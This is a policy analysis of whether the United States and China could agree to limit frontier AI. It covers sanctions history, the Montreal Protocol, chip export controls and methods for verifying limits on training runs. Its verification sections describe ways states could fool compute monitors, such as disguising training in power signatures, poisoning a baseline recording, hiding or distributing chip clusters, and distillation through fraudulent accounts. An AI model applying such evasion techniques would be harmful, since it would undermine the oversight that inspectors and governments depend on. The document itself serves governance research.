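Hufbauer and colleagues examined 174 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They split some cases by goal, which gave 204 observations, and judged 34% of these at least partly successful. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. An observation could therefore count as a success even if the goal was only partly achieved and sanctions made only a modest contribution.

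Their success rates depend heavily on the goal and on how friendly the two sides were beforehand:

| Goal | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Other major policy change | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All goals, including two not shown | 46% | 33% | 19% |

The 40% success rate for weakening hostile militaries is less encouraging than it looks because the successes include the two world wars. Of the nine successes against hostile countries, seven involved military force or the threat of it. Some of the other percentages are based on only a handful of cases. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions succeeded against 47% of democracies but only 28% of autocracies. The countries imposing sanctions accounted for only slightly more of the target's trade in successful cases (33%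 on average) than in failures (29%).

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed an earlier edition of the study, which had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. In Pape's view, force had settled 18 of the other 35, eight had no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

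Researchers disagree about sanctions partly because they ask different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count cases where sanctions helped force to succeed. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists and sceptics both cite the original study to support their views. CNAS (2019) reports a later academic consensus that conventional sanctions bring some meaningful change about 40% of the time, and that most narrowly targeted ones do so about 20% of the time.

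The 4% and 34% figures largely leave out threats that worked without being carried out. They are also poor guides to export controls on AI chips, because Pape separates sanctions, which aim to change a government's mind, from a "strategic embargo", which aims to delay its military progress by denying it specific goods. An embargo can do that without any concession from the target. But if Western countries want to use chips to make China accept limits on AI, the low success rates against hostile autocracies apply.

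### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement to give up a dangerous technology. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Every UN member has joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the agreement covers.

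The Montreal Protocol combined a penalty for staying out with a reward for joining. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Poorer members got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. The fund started at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

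Trade restrictions and the fund reinforce each other. Suppose a country saves 10 a year by staying out, but would lose 25 a year if the whole world refused to trade with it, and proportionally less if only some countries did. Without the fund, the country gains by joining once members make up 40% of its market. If the fund covers half the cost of joining, staying out saves only 5, and the threshold falls to 20%. Each new member also increases the trade that outsiders lose, so early members make it easier to attract later ones.

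The protocol also survived a serious violation in China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later they used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Although there were no inspectors in China, the authorities there acted on this outside evidence and closed illegal factories, and emissions soon fell.

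CFCs were much easier to give up than frontier AI will be. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage. The limits on trade with non-members also worked because the first members made most of the world's CFCs. A similar arrangement for AI could attract countries that want to buy chips and models, but it would be weak without China, which could supply countries that stayed out.

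### What this means for China and for smaller AI powers

| Country | Main tools | Dependence on those applying them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Threats to loans and protection | Very high | Cancelled its plutonium plant |
| Taiwan | Threats to fuel, arms and protection | Very high | Stopped, after a second attempt |
| Ukraine | Payments and assurances | High | Gave up its warheads, later invaded |
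| Libya | Sanctions, talks, fear of attack | Moderate | Gave up its programme |
| Iran | Sanctions and talks, later bombing | Moderate, mostly through oil | Limits held until the US left |
| Pakistan | Aid cuts, often waived | Moderate | Built a bomb |
| North Korea | Sanctions and aid | Very low | Built a bomb |

China is a difficult target by almost every measure in this record. It is an autocracy and a rival of the United States, it provides its own defence, and its AI programme is already well advanced. The United States accounted for about 11% of its goods trade in 2024. Western countries together accounted for more than a third, but to use that leverage they would have to act together and would suffer heavily themselves. The main exception is China's dependence on foreign advanced chips, though this weakens as China makes more of its own. Threats alone are therefore unlikely to make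 China accept limits on AI.

China could still help to restrain other countries on AI, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, because it has influence over countries that would ignore the United States. Bell et al. (2023) count collaboration with the Soviet Union in building the nonproliferation system among the successes of American policy, although the two were bitter rivals. The Soviet Union didn't want its own allies to have nuclear weapons.

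The Gulf states are more promising targets for Western pressure. They rely on the United States for defence, and in 2009 the United Arab Emirates gained access to American nuclear technology by promising not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. It now runs four South Korean reactors. But Saudi Arabia long resisted making the same promise, and in 2025 it signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. The Gulf states are also valuable customers, so they may doubt that Washington would cut them off, just as Pakistan doubted it in the 1980s.

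Smaller AI powers such as South Korea, Japan and Britain would find it very hard to resist if the United States insisted on limits, because they depend on it for security and computing power. None of them is near the frontier, so the main benefit would be to stop developers from moving there to escape American rules. The United States could waste this leverage. Its June 2026 limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models applied to allies too, which gives them a reason to build their own models, much as the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea in 1971 gave President Park a reason to want his own bomb.

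## Could countries check that an AI agreement was being kept?

The United States and China could start checking a ban on very large training runs almost at once, but only crudely. They would have to put inspectors in each other's data centres and switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't account for. Methods that would let the data centres keep running, and protect their owners' secrets, exist mostly as designs and early prototypes. A high limit would also be easier to check than a low one, because a training run that needs 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than one that needs 100.

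### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts of power, as much as several thousand homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building housing the chips needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place for its size.

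Few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China also makes some AI chips, and other countries could track those only with China's help.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to establish that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips, that known data centres do only the work their owners declare, that the declarations are true, and that the declared models meet the rules. A state could cheat by exploiting a gap in any one of these. The paper therefore proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state that got past one would probably run into another. The layers are security features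 in chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips | Usable now, with gaps |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Location and size | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
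| Inspectors and cameras | Missing chips, or chips running when they should be off | Hardware and building layout | Usable now |
| Sensors on power cables | Training disguised as ordinary use | The type of work, possibly more | Prototypes on single chips |
| Network devices | Undeclared data entering or leaving | Very little, if they work as designed | Designs only |
| Security features in chips | Location and activity | Potentially everything on the chip, if insecure | Some exist, but states could probably defeat them |
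| Re-running parts of a training record | False records | Code, data and model, unless a sealed facility does it | Needs data centres that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything a participant knows | Anything a participant knows | Usable now |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | Often far more than a treaty requires | In use now |

### Finding the chips

Governments could begin with sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace all but around a million. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

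*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed. Export controls need similar tracking, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could use those controls to test the methods before a treaty depends on them.

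A chip could also report its location. Servers in known places would send it signals and time its replies, since a distant chip can't reply as fast as a nearby one. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

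Satellites are useful for finding large undeclared data centres. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Small sites are also harder to find in electricity records, which foreign inspectors would need the power company's help to get.

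### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector standing next to a rack of chips can't tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The owner's software could fake the power and temperature readings that the chips report, so inspectors need equipment that the owner doesn't control. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is developing such equipment.

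In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current it drew while training and running 17 language models and while doing 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software could distinguish training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recorded current, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is recognisable because each step ends with an update to the model's weights, which briefly lowers the power draw.

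Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth slips small updates into long stretches of ordinary use, and the software caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. That rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a cheat who escaped detection would make slower progress.

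The sensor also creates a security risk, because attackers have used similar signals to work out a model's structure and even its weights. But the software did almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second. Inspectors could agree to use a much slower sensor, which would probably reveal less, much as the INF Treaty's inspectors accepted the limited information from a neutron detector.

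In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only the permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching software to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The original recording is the weak point, because if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute sample completely hid one kind of cheating, with no warning that anything was wrong.

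Both experiments used a single chip. A data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's rate. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of sensors together, but someone needs to test that in a real data centre.

Other devices would monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that computes a hash of everything that passes through, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, from which nobody can reconstruct the original. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The owner would send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner had misreported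 one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of those records.

The gateway would make it hard to send the results of secret training out of the building over the network, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk. Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

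Scher and Thiergart also like the simpler idea of slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, but a chip that answers questions mostly sends text. Inspectors could, for example, let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but give the group a very slow link to everything else. They would need to examine the cables, but not the owner's code.

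Inspectors could check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The company would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors would start from one copy, run the next stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next copy. They would then add up the computing time used for all the verified work and see whether the company had enough left over for a secret project. Each side would worry about theft, so the checks would have to take place in a data centre that both trusted, and none exists yet.

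Similar accounts could support an agreement on pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much compute they use for research, safety and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. They say their basic method of logging and auditing is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a reported 20% could be as high as 26%. That error would be tolerable for an agreement on pacing but not for a ban.

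### People who know about a violation

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could reveal a secret project through the engineers who work on it. These methods need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each person in a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would report it that year would be 18% with 20 people and over 99% with 500.

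The actual chance of staff exposing a violation would vary a lot, because a government would choose loyal staff and might threaten their families. The Soviet Union hid the full scale of its germ weapons programme for 17 years, even though the programme had tens of thousands of staff. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or break into computers. But a government that detects a violation may not want to reveal how it did so, which can make its evidence hard for other countries to check.

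### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put most of these methods into one draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it expects the result to be human extinction. The draft measures training by the total number of calculations:

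- It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would then update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

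Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take too long to break the main limit. They assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed, which is nearly 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Sixteen of them manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so they need around 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²². The same assumption gives these times for larger clusters, and for a limit of 10²⁷ that two other proposals use:

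| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly easy to police, because a violator would need a site that satellites can see. A limit of 10²⁴ would be much harder, because 100 chips in a shipping container could exceed it in four months, and one of Scher and Thiergart's isolated groups of 128 chips could do so in about three. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips could exceed it in a month using 4% of its computing time, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of what it did.

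If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off. David (in Somerville) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that data centres would probably have to switch off under a pause signed today. Better verification tools would let them turn back on, which would make a treaty easier to accept.

The draft's enforcement rules have a large gap. A country suspected of hiding a site would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only if an executive council approved the visit by consensus. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Baruch Plan would have ruled out this kind of veto. Blocking an inspection would at least look suspicious, though a country might also do it to protect legitimate military secrets.

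If a violation continued, other members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. The US and China seem very unlikely to accept either rule today, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

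### Cheaper training, hidden chips and models that already exist

Any limit on compute gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to worry about ordinary consumer computers.

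The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

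The researchers may themselves be AI models. The draft says that in August 2025 existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could let data centres run them fairly freely. AI now does a growing share of that research, as Amodei warned in September 2026, so inspectors would also need to know what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues think that is much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model.

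Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to be the first problem that defeats inspectors. If a government tried hard to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, they don't think others could rule out that it existed, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. Reaching 10²⁴ wouldn't by itself give the owner a lead, since dozens of existing models used more compute, but the site could reach 10²⁶ in four months.

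If inspectors track every new chip, hidden stocks of AI chips should shrink, because a country that cheats can't add to its stock and the chips usually last only a few years. An agreement would be most vulnerable to hidden chips at the start and to better algorithms later on.

A cheat could also spread its chips across many sites and connect them to train one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each might be able to do this, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use at least as much power as 100 H100s, far too many to keep inspectors at every one. Under the draft, chips in small clusters would move into fewer buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

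The draft treaty is weakest on improvements to existing models. Developers can make a finished model more capable with extra training, better prompts or more computing time per answer. The draft limits the extra training to 10²³ calculations, but 16 unmonitored H100 chips could reach that in 73 days. A limit on training doesn't cover better prompts, and anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. The treaty's technical staff would test models and tighten the limits if they found worrying abilities, but they couldn't remove abilities that models already had.

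Scher and Thiergart still believe that many AI agreements could be verified soon if governments wanted them badly enough, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is plausible for a high limit lasting a few years, but much less plausible for what the draft's supporters want, a limit as low as 10²⁴ that lasts for decades.

### Agreements that need little checking

The draft treaty starts with much easier steps. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other essential services. No inspector could confirm in advance that a country would keep this promise. A victim would probably notice an attack, but might find it difficult to prove who was responsible.

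In the second stage, the two countries would tell each other in confidence where their main AI data centres are and give notice of very large training runs. Each could compare the other's list with its own satellite pictures, and a large site missing from the list would be an early sign of bad faith. Neither would have to open its buildings to the other or limit its models.

Shared test results need a little more checking if the model is unreleased, because a company could submit a safe model for testing and use a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the model in a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved, then confirming that the company uses the same model afterwards. Today's chips may not be secure enough for this against a determined government.

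The United States and China could develop verification tools together before they agree on any limits. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on. A first trial could put power sensors in a data centre that held no secrets, with engineers from each country trying to fool the other's detector. American and Soviet scientists set a good precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both governments ratified treaties they had signed in the 1970s to limit underground tests.

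## How much leverage do advanced chips give Western countries?

Western countries can slow Chinese AI development considerably by withholding chips, but they haven't used that power to get an agreement on AI risk. Chinese developers want far more computing power than China can produce, and a few firms in the United States and allied countries could supply the rest. The Chinese government would have a reason to accept limits on AI if doing so ended the chip controls, but the US government has never publicly offered that trade.

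### Who can block what

Making an AI chip takes machines, processors and memory from several countries, and each government can stop its own firms from selling to China.

| Country | Main firms | What they supply | What China can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | Machines that print circuits | Older ASML machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Machines that coat and etch silicon wafers | Chinese toolmakers such as Naura |
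| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Machines that deposit, etch and inspect circuits | Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Finished processors | The Chinese chipmaker SMIC |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Fast memory | Stockpiles, and the Chinese firm CXMT |
| United States | Nvidia, AMD | Chip designs | Huawei |

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, says in the CFR podcast interview *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that chipmaking machines matter most. The five toolmakers in the table produce the vast majority of advanced equipment. ASML's best machines print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times, which is slow and ruins more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese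 engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

The United States can also block sales by foreign firms. Under its foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad with American technology can need an American licence. The first Trump administration used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The Biden administration then extended it from one company to a whole country, for certain types of chip. McGuire thinks it is impossible to remove American technology from advanced chipmaking, so the rule should keep working.

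Export controls on chips can strain relations with allies. Dutch and Japanese firms have continued to service some machines in Chinese factories, and a bill in Congress would compel both countries to match American restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Allies also face Chinese retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from its Chinese factories, and European carmakers soon ran short of basic chips.

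All of this leverage depends on peace around Taiwan. A war there could stop TSMC's factories and leave Western countries short of chips too.

### How the controls changed

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. McGuire recalls that officials expected AI to keep improving as developers used more computing power. He wasn't sure it would, but thought the policy would be worthwhile either way.

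Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. When the US tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the Trump administration reversed its policy on the H20 in 2025, explains that the chip has too little computing power to train large models well, but that its fast memory makes it very good at running them.

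The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, then promised in July to license them again. In August it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales to China if they gave the US Treasury 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20% (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). On 8 December he also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25% share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). That morning, a US attorney in Texas had announced the interception of $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s (ChinaTalk, *EMERGENCY POD*).

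By then Beijing was the more reluctant party. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which would add around 5% to the estimated computing power in China at the end of 2025.

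On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its chip rules again, restricting Chinese developers' use of American chips in other countries' data centres and requiring those data centres to identify the customers they serve. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so in principle he could link the chip rules to those talks.

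So far, export controls on advanced chips have tightened and loosened over trade, revenue and smuggling, never because of anything China did about AI safety. So Chinese officials have no reason yet to think that restraint would get them more chips.

### What the controls have done

Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that export controls and a lack of capital together held them back, especially startups. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They probably would not have ordered so many if Huawei could supply enough.

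Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 AI chips, the US government's internal figure, to more than 700,000. Rhodium Group says the higher figure included processors that TSMC had made for two obscure Chinese firms, which secretly passed them to Huawei. Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million of its newest chips by July 2025. Huawei's main AI chip that year had about four-fifths of the nominal speed of Nvidia's H100, which was launched in 2022. In June 2026 David Feith, a former Trump official who supports export controls, testified that China's best chips were falling further behind.

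The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. They are about as far behind American models as they were on average between 2023 and 2025, so four years of controls have not clearly widened the gap. China might have caught up without the controls, but nobody can test that. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded by developing software and models that need less computing power. McGuire expects the controls to hurt more over time, because each generation of frontier models needs more chips than the last.

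Chinese developers have also got around the controls with smuggled chips. The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of AI chips from Nvidia. American officials suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. They began investigating in 2024 but did not add Megaspeed to their export blacklist until November 2026.

Renting advanced chips was easier than smuggling them because it was legal. McGuire said in the spring that DeepSeek could have trained its whole next model on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers without breaking any American law. The November rule should make this much harder in third countries if data centres actually check who their customers are.

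Chip controls can do little about distillation from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies have to spot such accounts themselves. Distillation helps a laboratory catch up cheaply, but the laboratory still needs chips to serve its customers and to get ahead of the model it copied. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls also can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

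### How much more the United States could withhold

American leverage depends on the difference between what China would get under loose controls and under strict ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates both. In the loose scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the strict one, it blocks renting and smuggling and cancels the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use:

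| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the American total is about the same in both scenarios, strict controls would leave Chinese companies with 58% of the computing power they would otherwise have in 2027. By 2030 they would have 29% or 60%, depending on Chinese chipmaking. If their computing power doubles every year, strict controls would set them back by about nine months in 2027, and by about 21 or nine months, respectively, in 2030.

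That is a serious setback for a country four to nine months behind, though a delay in computing power does not necessarily delay models by the same amount. It also wouldn't stop Chinese AI development. This leverage might grow, because although China is making more of its own chips, its needs are rising too. If its factories struggle, access to American chips will be worth more in 2030 than it is now.

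### China's answer

China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and it later withheld the licences. Factories around the world soon risked running out of magnets.

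The US government agreed that July to license the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested this was a concession in return for magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with American chip technology. Weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. China paused its new controls, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

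China's pause on new rare earth controls was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November, China announced that it would extend the pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes a similar extension of the pause on export controls for metals used in chips and weapons.

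| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| Licences for five more, and controls on foreign products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to the US military | In force |

China announced the second extension eight days after the United States issued its rule on overseas data centres, so it chose not to retaliate at once. But the earlier suspensions lasted a year, and the shorter new ones let China threaten to bring the controls back every couple of months.

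China's threat to withhold magnets seems to work. When Trump was asked in November why Lutnick had been slow to act against Megaspeed, he suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. Chinese negotiators know that a president worried about losing access to magnets will hesitate to cut off chips.

China's rare-earth leverage also weakens when China uses it. After China cut off supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan found other sources and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Other countries can probably learn to refine metals sooner than China can learn to build ASML's best machines, so the balance may shift towards Western countries over time. In the next few years, though, each side can hurt the other badly.

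### Threatening to throttle

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten throttling (deliberately holding back China's AI progress) and then drop the threat in exchange for an agreement in which both countries slow down.

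Goldstein and Salib would hold China back only if it refused a deal. Amodei and many supporters of strict controls would do so whether or not China agreed to anything, so that the United States would have room to slow down.

In the earlier worked example, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, China's payoff when the United States holds back is 68 if it races and 40 if it holds back too. A penalty for racing must therefore exceed 28 to change China's choice.

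| Penalty | If China races | If China holds back | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 40 | Race |
| 40, only if it races | 28 | 40 | Hold back |
| 40, whatever it does | 28 | 0 | Race |
| 40 if it races, 20 if it doesn't | 28 | 20 | Race |

A penalty that applies whatever China does makes China poorer or slower but no more willing to agree, because it is still 28 better off racing. Today's chip controls are a penalty of this kind. To turn them into leverage, Washington would have to offer to lift a large part of them, and an offer to lift half might not be enough.

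Strict controls might delay China by about nine months, but nobody knows whether that delay would amount to a penalty of 28 on this scale. The prize for racing alone is worth 100, so China would lose 28 if throttling cut its chance of winning from 100% to 72%. A penalty that large seems achievable if the race is close and short, but less so if it lasts for decades.

The penalty also works only if the United States restrains itself. If American companies race anyway, China loses 42 by holding back, so a penalty of 40 wouldn't be enough to deter it from racing. With a penalty of 30, China would hold back only if it were at least 86% sure that the United States would too. A penalty of 40 lowers that threshold to 14%. The United States is as tempted to race alone as China is, and American law would have to reduce that temptation, because withholding chips from China doesn't.

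China must also believe that Washington would keep its promise to ease the controls. If China thought there was only a 60% chance of that, a penalty of 40 would be worth 24 as leverage. The chance has to be above 70%, and after the H20 and H200 reversals and Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal, Chinese officials could reasonably put it below that.

The threat may weaken as Chinese chips improve. If it loses a quarter of its force each year, a penalty of 40 falls to 30 after a year and 22.5 after two, dropping below 28 after about 15 months. A penalty that starts at 80 would stay above 28 for a little over three and a half years. Rhodium Group's figures suggest that the decline could be slower, or not happen at all by 2030, but an agreement that relied only on chips would still be risky. The two countries would need to use the time to build verification, or become worried enough about AI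 that neither wanted to race alone.

### The case against trading chips for safety

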